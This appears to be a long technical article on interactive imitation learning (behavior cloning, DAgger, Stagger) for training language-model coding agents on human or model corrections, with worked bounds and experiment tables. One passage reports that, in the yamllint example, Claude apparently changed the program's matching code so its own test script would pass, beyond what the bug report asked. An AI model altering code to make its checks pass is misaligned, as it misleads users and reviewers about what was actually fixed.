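# Training language models on human corrections that are sometimes wrong: lessons from interactive imitation learning

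## How interactive imitation learning works and how it maps onto language models

Interactive imitation learning trains a machine to act by correcting it while it works. The learner attempts a task, a corrector says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections and tries again. The method comes from robotics and computer games, where the corrector was typically a planning program or a person with a joystick. Developers of language models follow the same structure when they train on people's edits of a model's outputs. Roboticists call the corrector an "expert" and mostly assume it is one. People who edit a model's text miss errors, repair them badly and occasionally break a correct answer, so it matters exactly which parts of the theory depend on the corrector being right.

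### A coding agent takes a wrong turn

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of one such correction, made while fixing a bug in yamllint, a program that checks files written in the YAML format. Users can tell yamllint to ignore certain files, but according to the bug report this setting failed when a user gave a list of patterns instead of a single string. A coding agent built on an open model with 32 billion parameters searched for the word "ignore", opened the right file, config.py, then opened two others, and then went through the same files again fifty lines at a time. After 29 turns it had not found the fault, and a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over. It read the rest of config.py, found that the code accepted only a string, wrote a script that reproduced the error, edited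 the code and submitted a patch that resolved the bug.

Suppose that a human engineer, instead of a model, looks over the agent's work after turn 29 and does the same thing. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. The *state* is the information the policy has when it acts: the bug report, the agent's commands so far and the computer's replies. An *action* is one turn, made up of some reasoning followed by a command. The full sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, T, counted here in turns. If the engineer had fixed the bug alone from the start, the result would have been a *demonstration*. The engineer's action at turn 30 is a *correction*, which replaces the agent's own action in a state that the agent reached by itself. Data from such states is *on-policy*.

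### Behavior cloning and the growth of small errors

The simplest way to use a corrector is to collect demonstrations and train the policy to predict the corrector's action in every recorded state. This is called *behavior cloning*, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the policy is a language model. In SFT, training raises the probability the model gives to each token the corrector wrote.

Demonstrations contain only the states that a competent corrector reaches. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes the result in a driving game. A simple linear predictor learned a human player's steering well, with similar error on training and held-out images, but the car still drove off the road. The learner eventually steers a little differently from the human, which moves the car away from the middle of the road. The images then look unlike the training images, and the next error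 becomes more likely. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts is called *covariate shift*. In language modeling it is usually called exposure bias, as *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) notes.

How bad can it get? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let e be the probability that the learner picks a wrong action in a state taken from the corrector's own trajectories. Assume the worst, namely that after one wrong action the learner is lost and pays the full cost at every remaining step. A mistake at step t then costs T − t further steps. The chance of going wrong at any given step is at most e, so the expected loss is at most

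e × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = e × T(T − 1)/2.

The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) give the argument in this form. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the loss comes to 4.95 steps per attempt. About one attempt in ten contains a mistake, and those attempts lose half their length on average. If each mistake lost only one step and did not affect later steps, the loss would be Te, or 0.1 steps per attempt.

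The usual bound is T²e, which is 10 in this example. The factor of two arises because e is an average over the whole trajectory, and the mistakes may be spread unevenly. If they all fall in the first decision, the policy has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and losing all 100 steps. Its expected loss is then twice that of a policy with the same average error rate whose mistakes are spread evenly. This distribution is plausible for a coding agent, because it has to find the faulty file first and everything else depends on that.

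The effect also occurs in sequence prediction. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner only predicts the next item of a sequence. Its input is the correct previous item during training and its own previous guess afterwards. SFT trains a language model in the same way. At T = 100 and e = 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

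These are worst cases. Many practitioners find that behavior cloning works, and newer theory, notably *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), weakens the case against it when training uses the logarithmic loss that is standard for language models. Lauffer and colleagues measured whether coding agents drift in practice. They took two models trained by behavior cloning on Claude's trajectories, sampled 50 attempts per model on ten bugs, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and computed a distance between the learners' vectors and Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that, while separate samples of Claude's own attempts stayed close together. This shows that the learners' states do drift away from Claude's. It does not establish that the error rate per turn rises with the distance, which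 the quadratic argument also needs, because two competent programmers can take different routes through the same code.

One mistake can lead to more when a learner bases its next action on its previous ones. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to brake from a human driver. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now, so the previous action predicts the next one well, and the car learns to rely on it. After braking once by mistake, it keeps braking. This mechanism fits language models well because they always have their own previous actions in view. The yamllint agent, which read the same three files over and over, closely resembles that car, although nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

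### DAgger

If training covers the wrong states, the obvious remedy is to ask for labels in the right ones. An early version of the idea trains a separate policy for every time step, each on the states that the previous policies lead to. This works on paper, but a task with 100 steps needs 100 policies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), needs only one policy at a time:

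1. Collect demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy on the task and record every state it visits. At each step, let the corrector act with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β.
3. Ask the corrector for the right action in each recorded state.
4. Add these pairs of states and actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
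6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on validation tasks.

The corrector's answers in step 3 go into the dataset without interrupting the learner. Bagnell compares this to a driving instructor whose preferred steering angle the system records without turning the wheel. The mixing parameter β is needed because the first policies are poor and would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better policy never sees. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that the usual formula for β looks like a weighted average of two actions but means a random switch between the corrector and the learner. In round one β is 1, so the corrector chooses every action. Afterwards β can fall gradually, for instance by half each round, or drop straight to 0. The theory requires only that its average over all rounds tend to zero.

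The proof justifies pooling old and new data by treating imitation as a problem in *online learning*, where a player commits to a policy in each round and only then learns that round's loss. The player's regret is the difference between the player's average loss and the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight. A method is "no-regret" if this difference shrinks to zero over many rounds. When the losses are strongly convex, one no-regret method is to pick the policy with the lowest total loss over all past rounds. Retraining on the pooled data does this, provided that the loss in round i is the rate of disagreement with the corrector in the states that policy i visits.

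Each policy's loss is therefore measured on the states that policy reaches. When regret is near zero, the average of these losses is close to the loss of the best single policy on the pooled data, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. That policy rarely disagrees with the corrector in the states it reaches. Behavior cloning gives low disagreement only in the states the corrector reaches.

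It remains to turn a rate of disagreement into a cost. Compare an attempt in which the learner acts for t steps and the corrector finishes the job with an attempt in which the learner acts for t − 1 steps and the corrector finishes. The two differ in a single action. If learner and corrector would have done the same thing there, nothing changes. If not, the cost rises by at most u, the *recovery cost*: the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the corrector acts from then on. Adding up T such comparisons gives the bound

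cost of learner ≤ cost of corrector + uTe,

plus a constant that does not grow with T, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. For T = 100 and e = 0.001, a recovery cost of 1 gives 0.1 extra steps and a recovery cost of 5 gives 0.5, where behavior cloning could lose 10.

The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is. In the formula for behavior cloning, e is an error rate on the corrector's own trajectories, while in DAgger's formula it is the error rate of the best policy on a pool that includes all the situations the learner's mistakes led to, which is probably harder to fit. Bagnell acknowledges that either some policy in the series comes close to the corrector, or the supervised learning problem has become too hard to solve. Neural networks also don't satisfy the assumption about the shape of the loss, so for language models the guarantee is an analogy supported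 by experience. And 100 rounds of human labeling would cost far more than most projects could pay.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

DAgger's advantage over behavior cloning depends entirely on u. Duisterhof and colleagues contrast a walk across a flat field with a walk along a mountain ridge. The walker may stumble equally often in both places, but a stumble in the field sets the walker back a step or two, while on the ridge it ends the walk. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T, and uTe becomes T²e, the figure for behavior cloning. DAgger gains by teaching the learner what to do after a mistake, so it has no advantage when the learner can't recover.

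The yamllint agent's mistakes were recoverable. For 29 turns it only searched and read files, so each wasted turn set it back by about one turn and left the codebase unharmed. An agent that overwrites the only copy of a file, or sends a message to a customer, can't undo the action. A person can still write a label for the state after the file is lost ("apologize and ask for a backup"), but preventing the loss requires a lower error rate just before it.

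The recovery cost u also depends on the corrector. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small if the corrector can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would normally have been in. For the same task, u is therefore smaller with an engineer who can untangle an agent's half-finished edits than with one who can't.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. A human player supplied the correct joystick position for each game image. The learner was a linear regression that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so they measured success by falls per lap. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 labeled images. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data, because the human's laps were all alike and included few recoveries. Bagnell reports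 that it failed three to four times per lap. SMILe, an earlier interactive method that chooses at random among the policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap at the end. DAgger hardly ever fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the corrector was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each move. The learner had to predict which of four buttons to press from about 27,000 features of the screen and recent actions. Each round added 5,000 labeled states. Stages were around 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds, the best version of DAgger, which halved the corrector's share of control (β) each round, got 3,030 units along on average. Handing control to the learner right after the first round worked almost as well, at 2,980 units, but reducing β by only a tenth each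 round slowed learning considerably. The behavior-cloning learner stopped improving because Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right up against a wall.

In a third test, which is closer to text, the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. Reading each letter on its own gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter, as in SFT, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is small, and the authors note that the previous guess is only a small part of the input. In a language model's long answer, most of the input may be the model's own output.

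These experiments provide little evidence about fallible human correctors. Only one person corrected the kart, and the paper reports no error rate for that person or for the planner, which was designed to be nearly optimal. The game also put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, which made recovery easy.

### From steering to text

The table sets the racing game beside two kinds of language-model task.

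| | Racing game | Coding agent | Single written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | current image | task, commands and replies so far | prompt and text so far |
| Action | joystick position | one turn | one token, one step or the whole answer |
| Label | the human's joystick position | the turn the corrector would have taken | an edit or a rewrite |
| Horizon | about 1,000 per lap | up to about 80 turns | thousands of tokens, or 1 answer |
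| What produces the next state | the game | the computer's reply | adding the new text to the old |

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the algorithm almost unchanged, treating the whole interaction history as the state and a turn as the action. A random switch decides at each turn whether the student model or a stronger teacher model acts. The teacher supplies its own version of the turn in every state, and the student trains to reproduce that version token by token. Lauffer and colleagues depart further from DAgger. They let the student run to a random turn, have the stronger model finish the task, discard attempts that fail the unit tests, and train only on the stronger model's turns. Because the later states are no longer the student's own, the method loses DAgger's formal guarantee, as they acknowledge. Both teams used models as correctors,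 which can cheaply label every turn of every attempt. A human is more likely to do what Claude did with yamllint, stepping in once and carrying on to the end.

The mapping to language models is loose in several places, starting with the unit of action, which could be a turn or a token. An attempt of 100 turns at 300 tokens a turn has 30,000 tokens. An error rate of 0.001 per turn gives a worst case of 10 lost turns. The same rate per token gives a worst case of 900,000 lost tokens, thirty times as many as the attempt contains, so the bound is useless. Anyone who uses these formulas has to choose the unit first and measure the error rate in that unit.

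The scoring also differs, because coding benchmarks count an attempt as passed or failed, so the total cost cannot exceed 1 however long the attempt. Foster and colleagues scale the behavior-cloning bound by the range of the total score, which reduces the worst case on a pass-or-fail task to about Te, an extra 10% of failures in the running example. The recovery cost is then the largest drop in the chance of success that a single mistake can cause.

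Text is also more predictable than driving. When a model writes a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, with no wind or wheel slip to alter it. The next state is uncertain only when a tool, a user or some other part of the outside world replies. A developer can therefore restore any earlier point in a text exactly and show it to a second corrector, or to the same one a month later. People correcting text also have time to think, and do not have to make five decisions a second. Spencer and colleagues remark that people find it hard to supply quick control inputs for a vehicle whose movements do not respond to them.

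A single-turn answer has no outside environment. If the whole answer counts as one action, the horizon is 1 and T²e equals Te, so compounding errors are no reason to prefer corrections to demonstrations. Errors can compound only within the answer, where an early wrong step in a calculation can cause later ones.

The mapping is loosest for the labels. DAgger assumes that the corrector labels every state, but people do not label every token. Suppose an editor rewrites a model's sentence from the fifth word on. The new fifth word is strictly a correction, because it belongs to a state that the model reached. The sixth word follows the editor's fifth, so from there on the rewrite is a demonstration, even though the sentence opens with the model's words. The editor may have approved the first four words or may only have skimmed them. There are also usually many good ways to continue a sentence,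 whereas a standard presentation of DAgger such as Santana's assumes one reference action per state. A count of disagreements would treat a harmless paraphrase as a mistake.

The theorems do not require the labels to be good. Foster and colleagues state that the expert may be an arbitrary policy, and the bounds only compare the learner's performance with the corrector's, so a learner that copies a careless engineer satisfies them. To get a good policy from the loop, we must also assume that the label is what a good policy would do in that state. The yamllint episode gives some reason to doubt this assumption. After Claude had repaired the fault, its own test script still failed because the pattern "ign-trail" did not match a file called ign-trail.yaml. Claude then appears to have changed yamllint's matching code so that the pattern would match, which the bug report had not asked for. The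 unit tests passed, and Lauffer and colleagues' training data includes the episode as an example of how to fix the bug.

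## When correcting the model's own outputs beats training on demonstrations

Suppose a software team has 200 hours of an engineer's time to improve a coding agent. The engineer can fix bugs alone and hand over the records as demonstrations, or watch the agent work and correct it. This comparison assumes for now that the engineer is always right, and random errors in the labels would change it. The quadratic worst case for behavior cloning, which suggests that corrections should win on any long task, is rarer than roboticists long believed.

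### Why demonstrations are often enough

The classic argument multiplies two estimates. A learner that chooses among B candidate policies after seeing n demonstrations has an error rate per step of roughly (log B)/n, and an error at any of the T steps can cost up to R, the full range of the total score. Foster and colleagues accept that each estimate is tight on its own, and that the product, RT(log B)/n, is correct for a learner that only counts its disagreements with the corrector. The product does not describe a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. This loss sums the negative log probabilities that the learner gives to the corrector's actions. Over a whole attempt, the sum equals the negative log probability of the entire sequence, so the loss fits complete attempts as well as single steps.

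The rest of the proof is short. Let p be the chance that learner and corrector disagree at least once in an attempt, measured in the states that the corrector reaches. Now let the learner act. Until the first disagreement it stays in states that the corrector would have reached too, so its own chance of a disagreement is also p. An attempt without a disagreement scores as well as the corrector's, and an attempt with one loses at most R. The expected loss is therefore at most Rp, and p shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that doesn't involve T. With probability 1 − δ, the loss is at most

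8R log(2B/δ)/n.

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.5 percentage points on a pass-or-fail task, where R is 1. It is the same whether a demonstration lasts ten turns or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, as DAgger's does. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot with horizons from 50 to 500 steps and on the Atari game Beamrider with horizons from 50 to 300. The learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either when the total score was held to a fixed range. Simplified experiments with text generation gave similar but less clear results.

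The result assumes that the corrector is one of the candidate policies, so that enough data would let the learner copy it exactly. It also assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, log B would itself grow with T, and DAgger would regain an advantage because its bound contains the recovery cost u in place of R. The formula further assumes that the corrector always does the same thing in the same state, but people rarely phrase a correction the same way twice. For correctors who vary, the guaranteed loss falls only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. On a pass-or-fail task, it still does not depend on T.

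Under the same assumptions, interaction cannot improve on the bound in general. The proof uses a task with two states. Nearly all attempts start in a familiar state, about one in n starts in a rare one, and each attempt stays in the state where it starts. The learner knows what to do in the familiar state but has two candidate answers for the rare one. If the rare state has a probability of exactly 1/n, there is about a 37% chance that it never comes up in n attempts, and the learner then has to guess. A wrong guess loses a point at each of the T steps whenever the rare state occurs, which averages T/n per attempt. It doesn't matter whether the corrector acts or only labels, because neither the corrector nor the learner can make the rare state occur. Corrections teach a learner to deal with the results of its own mistakes, and the rare state isn't one of those results. For a coding agent,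 the rare state might be a bug in a programming language that none of the practice tasks used.

Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which interaction does help, though they call the examples somewhat contrived. One task has two steps, with N possible first moves. Half of them are good, and the corrector picks at random among those. A learner that has only demonstrations, and must settle on one of the candidate policies, needs a number of demonstrations proportional to N to find out which moves are good. An interactive learner doesn't need to find this out. It chooses its first move at random, picks a bad one half the time, and asks the corrector what to do next. After a handful of attempts it knows how to recover, and it scores as well as the corrector. Similarly, learning to repair a weak opening in a piece of writing may be easier than learning to produce every good one. In another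 example, the learner deliberately enters a state that the corrector always avoids, because the corrector's answer there reveals the rest of its policy, a kind of exploration that DAgger doesn't do.

### What a correction costs

The impossibility result compares n demonstrations with n attempts that the corrector labels in every state, but a team that pays by the hour cares about the number of labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, compare the two methods by that number. Their algorithm, Stagger (state-wise DAgger), runs the current policy, picks one random state from the attempt, asks the corrector for the right action there, updates the policy and repeats. After N labels, the loss is at most about uT log B/N.

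Let c be the price of such a label relative to one step of a demonstration. The money for N such labels could instead buy cN steps of demonstration, or cN/T complete demonstrations. Behavior cloning on those demonstrations has a bound of about RT log B/(cN), which is weaker than Stagger's bound when c is well below R/u.

Stagger's gain in the two-state task comes from taking each label from a separate attempt. When c = 1, it gets nT labels from nT attempts for the same cost as n demonstrations of T steps each, and the rare state appears in about T of those attempts. A demonstration that starts in the rare state gives the same information T times. The calculation treats the learner's attempts as free, which is reasonable when a language model's attempt costs far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

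Suppose a coding agent's task is pass-or-fail, and no single mistake lowers its chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. Then R/u is 50, and corrections have the better guarantee as long as each costs well under 50 times as much as a demonstrated step. If a single wrong command can ruin the attempt, R/u is 1 and corrections have no advantage, because Li and Zhang assume that a correction costs at least as much as a demonstrated step.

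To estimate c for a person, suppose the engineer needs one minute for each turn of a demonstration. To label turn 30 of the agent's attempt, the engineer must first read the other 29 turns. The reading might take ten minutes and the label one more, so c would be 11. The engineer could then label turn 31 in another minute, so it would be wasteful to stop after one label. Li and Zhang acknowledge that a short run of corrections may take less effort than their model implies.

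Their experiments used four simulated robots with 1,000 steps per attempt, and the correctors were trained neural networks. Stagger matched or beat behavior cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. For the Walker robot, interaction still looked worthwhile at c = 3. A second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, starts from a stock of demonstrations and adds interactive labels. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone, and Li and Zhang construct a task in which labeling costs much less with the combination than with either one. Most language-model teams also start with some demonstrations.

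### Correctors that the learner cannot copy

All these bounds assume that the learner could copy the corrector perfectly given enough data, but often it can't. A small model may lack the capacity to reproduce a large one, and a human may act on information missing from the model's input, such as a phone call with the customer.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what next-token training does in such cases. They measure the misfit by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two policies produce the same distribution of trajectories and grows as the distributions separate. If m is the distance from the corrector to the best policy available to the learner, next-token training can settle on a policy whose distance is proportional to Tm, where T is the number of steps in the task. With 100 steps, a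 misfit of 0.001 becomes something like 0.1. In extreme cases, there is no limit to how many times larger than m the distance can be. For example, a policy may copy the corrector almost perfectly but give zero probability to one rare action. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as that action appears in the data, and training settles on a much worse policy instead.

Rohatgi and colleagues don't show that interaction helps here. They prove that growth in proportion to T affects every method that fits the steps one after another, including Forward, a forerunner of DAgger that trains one policy per step. Their example uses an exponentially small misfit, and they leave open whether other interactive methods avoid this growth. A different estimator does avoid it, but it has to compare pairs of policies over whole trajectories, which is impractical for large models. Mixing the corrector's probabilities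 into the loss fixes the zero-probability problem, but the corrector then has to be a model, because a human can't supply those probabilities.

Spencer and colleagues' analysis is more useful for deciding when a corrector must be available. They divide imitation problems into three regimes, which they illustrate with a drone learning to fly through a forest. In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the corrector's policy, and collecting more demonstrations is enough. They found that all the standard benchmarks they examined were in this regime and that plain behavior cloning solved them, so good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence about compounding errors.

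In the *hard* regime, the learner cannot represent the corrector, and its mistakes lead to states that the corrector never visits. Demonstrations therefore never show how to recover from those states. The loss can grow as T²e, and only interaction reduces it to uTe. This linear bound assumes that some candidate policy agrees with the corrector in most of the states the learner reaches. Rohatgi and colleagues do not assume this, so their result doesn't conflict with the bound.

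The *Goldilocks* regime lies between these. The learner is still imperfect, but the corrector occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches. If the learner reaches no state more than k times as often as the corrector does, behavior cloning loses at most kuTe or T²e, whichever is smaller. With T = 100, e = 0.001, u = 1 and k = 3, this bound is 0.3 steps, compared with 0.1 with interaction and 10 in the hard regime. Spencer and colleagues also show how to lower the bound to uTe in this regime without further input from the corrector. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in a simulator to find which states it reaches, then adjusts the training loss on the stored demonstrations accordingly.

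Spencer et al. (2021) suspect that many practical problems belong to the Goldilocks regime. For language models, whether corrections beat demonstrations probably depends on how people record the demonstrations. A full log of an engineer's session includes the wrong guesses and failed tests that finished patches leave out, and shows how the engineer recovered from them. A model trained on such logs may therefore learn some of what it would learn from corrections. The logs are easy to keep, so a team could try training on them before it sets up a correction loop.

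### Letting the student start and the teacher finish

Nobody knows B or u for a coding agent, so the theory can't settle the question without experiments. Lauffer and colleagues, who measured how coding agents' states drift from Claude's during an attempt, also tested whether training on corrections in those states produces better agents. The stronger model took over at a random turn, as in the yamllint case, and no later than turn 30.

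The experiment used students of two sizes. The 7-billion-parameter student had already trained on 5,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts, and its teacher was an open model with 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's attempts, and its teacher was Claude. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports in which a patch succeeds if it passes the tests for that bug. Corrections improved on behavior cloning by 14% in relative terms for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one.

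| Further training of the 32B student | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected attempts and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected attempts and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| The best mixture without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| The best mixture, training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |

A model trained on half demonstrations and half corrected attempts resolved 23 more bugs out of 500 (4.6 percentage points) than one trained on a similar amount of demonstrations alone. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points if we treat the two results as independent samples, so the gain is plausible but not certain. Early experiments also suggested that a mixture worked better than corrections or demonstrations alone.

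Lauffer and colleagues also let the student complete attempts by itself and trained it on only those that passed the unit tests. This did little or nothing for the smaller student and severely damaged the larger one. The last row of the table shows that training on the student's turns as well as Claude's removed nearly all of the benefit for the larger student, but made no difference for the smaller one. On-policy data helped when the student's attempts supplied the situations and a better policy supplied the actions.

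Successful attempts can do harm because some bugs are so easy that an agent can get stuck in a loop and still fix them. An attempt in which the agent reads the same file forty times then contributes forty nearly identical training examples. Lauffer and colleagues removed any attempt that repeated an identical action three times in a row, or that called a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. The filter removed only 3.6% of attempts at the larger size and 8.5% at the smaller, but it made a large difference to the smaller student. Before the extra training, that student resolved 13.3% of bugs on SWE-bench Lite, a related test set. Training raised this to 17% with the filter and lowered it to 11% without it. The yamllint attempt should have failed this check, because the student had viewed files more than 20 times in a row when Claude took over, but the paper presents it as training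 data.

Two further results suggest caution about the idea that corrections work by covering states that demonstrations miss. If they do, late takeovers should help more, since the student has drifted further by then. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrected attempts by the turn at which Claude took over and trained separately on an equal number from each group. Takeovers in turns 0–6 led to 31.0% of bugs resolved, turns 7–15 to 32.4%, and turns 16–30 to 32.6%. The order fits the theory, but the whole range is eight bugs, well within the noise. Corrections also did no better than demonstrations at reducing loops, the fault illustrated by the yamllint case. GPT-5, acting as a judge, attributed 58% of the student's failures to submit a patch to getting stuck in a loop. The share was 50% after training on 3,000 demonstrations, and 52% and 54% after training on the two mixtures.

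The method also relied on automatic tests to remove attempts that didn't end in a working patch. Of the attempts in which Claude could take over, 62% ended in a working patch on the main batch of tasks, but only 12% did on a harder batch. A team whose tasks have no tests would need another way to recognize failed corrections.

### DAgger against distillation and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison with students of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, all from the Qwen3 family. They trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks, and compared five methods:

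- SFT on the teacher's own attempts, keeping the 684 that passed the tests.
- Reinforcement learning with an algorithm called GRPO. The student tries each task eight times, and training favors the attempts that do better than the group average.
- On-policy distillation, in which the student writes and trains to match the teacher's token probabilities on its own text.
- DAgger in its turn-by-turn form.
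- A takeover variant, in which the student works for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' study.

The paper calls the takeover variant "AggreVaTe-style", after a successor of DAgger. The tests covered 466 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 would not build in the test setup.

| | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
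| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeover variant | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The ranking is the same at both sizes, with DAgger ahead of distillation by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 at 8B. The standard error of a success rate q on 466 tasks is the square root of q(1 − q)/466, which is 2.0 points for 23.4% and 2.1 for 27.3%. The standard error of the difference between two independent results is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.8 points here. DAgger's lead over distillation is therefore 1.4 standard errors at 4B and 1.2 at 8B, and either could be chance. Averaging the two sizes gives a lead of 3.75 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is stronger evidence but still below the usual threshold of two standard errors. DAgger's lead over SFT is 1.6 standard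 errors at 4B and 2.2 at 8B.

All methods were tested on the same bugs, so comparing them bug by bug could be more precise. At 4B, DAgger resolved 127 bugs and distillation 109. That gap of 18 would mean little if each method fixed many bugs that the other missed. But if they differed on only 60 bugs, with DAgger fixing 39 and distillation 21, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors. These figures exclude variation between training runs, which can easily be a point or two for small models.

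Other differences make it hard to attribute the result to on-policy states alone. SFT used 684 attempts, while DAgger had up to 2,560, in five rounds of 512, and kept every attempt that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the patch worked. The learning rates also differed. The reinforcement learning result is even less comparable, since GRPO trained on only 293 tasks. GRPO also has little to learn from when the student is this weak. At a success rate of 8%, all eight attempts at a task fail about half the time, which leaves no better-than-average attempt to reinforce.

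A more direct test of covariate shift measures how closely the student and teacher agree in the student's own states. Li and colleagues had each 4B student attempt 100 tasks and computed the reverse KL divergence from the teacher at each token. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the student's probability for a token and the teacher's, weighted by the student's probabilities, and it is 0 when the two agree exactly. During SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. Under both DAgger and the takeover variant it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. We should expect the rise under SFT if training keeps improving the fit in the teacher's states at the expense of the student's. It does not prove that the student made more mistakes, because harmless differences in wording also increase the divergence.

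Early in training, the student faces what Li and colleagues call the *cold-start* problem. A student that can fix only one bug in ten spends most of its attempts in hopeless situations, and a teacher who comments only on those has little chance to show what success looks like. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled student solved 9 of 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, against 12 for DAgger and 13 for the takeover variant. On 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, they solved 13, 20 and 20. These test sets are small, but distillation also had a higher divergence at that point, about 0.126 against 0.10.

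DAgger avoided the cold start by having the teacher take most of the turns. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. At 60%, the chance that the student acts five times in a row from a given turn is 0.4⁵, or 1%, so the data almost never contains anything like the yamllint agent's long loop. The takeover variant's data includes long stretches of the student's own work. It scored 2.8 and 2.5 points below DAgger, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. This is encouraging for training on human corrections, because people will mostly take over once.

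The correctors in both studies were models, and people could hardly match the amount they labeled. If attempts averaged 30 turns, labeling 2,560 of them would take 76,800 labels, or 1,280 hours at one minute each. Lauffer and colleagues' 961 takeovers would take 320 hours at 20 minutes each, not counting those that failed the tests. These correctors were also unreliable. Li and colleagues' teacher solved only 684 of the 2,338 training tasks, or 29%, so most of DAgger's training attempts probably ended in a wrong patch. DAgger still did at least as well as SFT on successes alone, perhaps because many turns in a failed attempt are sensible.

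### Choosing between demonstrations and corrections

Neither study supports giving up demonstrations. Lauffer and colleagues got their best results by mixing them with corrections, and in Li and colleagues' study, DAgger collects only demonstrations in the first round. The practical decision is therefore when to start adding corrections and how many to collect. The thresholds in the table are rough guides because they come from worst-case theoretical bounds.

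| | Spend the next hour on demonstrations if | Spend it on corrections if |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The task is a single answer or a few turns. | Attempts run to dozens of turns, and the agent reaches states that the demonstrations lack. |
| Recoverability | One wrong action usually ruins the attempt, so R/u is close to 1. | The corrector can still rescue most attempts after a mistake. |
| Labeling cost | A correction costs more than R/u times as much as a demonstrated step. | It costs much less than that, for instance because someone already reviews the agent's work. |
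| Starting quality | The agent goes wrong from the outset on most tasks. If corrections are unavoidable, let the corrector take most of the turns at first. | The agent makes a sensible start and then goes astray. |

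## Choosing which outputs to correct and what to ask of the corrector

A team that pays for corrections also has to tell the engineer what kind to make. For the yamllint agent, which was still stuck after 29 turns, the engineer could go through the record afterwards and write down the command the agent should have run at each turn, or take over at turn 30 and fix the bug. If the agent had submitted a faulty patch, the engineer could rewrite it. The engineer could also leave a comment, such as "You have already read config.py. Check what type the ignore setting accepts."

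| Form of correction | Effort | What the corrector sees | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling single steps afterwards | One decision per step, plus reading what came before | The record up to that step, but not what the suggested action would have led to | Actions that would not have worked, or that the person would not really have taken |
| Taking over and finishing | Watching, then ordinary work to the end | The result of every action after the takeover | Stepping in late or not at all |
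| Editing the whole output | Reading all of it, then changing some of it | The finished output, often without the steps that led to it | Missed faults in parts that look fine, and needless changes to parts that were right |
| Describing the fault in words | Reading all of it, then a sentence or two | The same as for an edit | A vague or mistaken diagnosis, or a good one that the next writer carries out badly |

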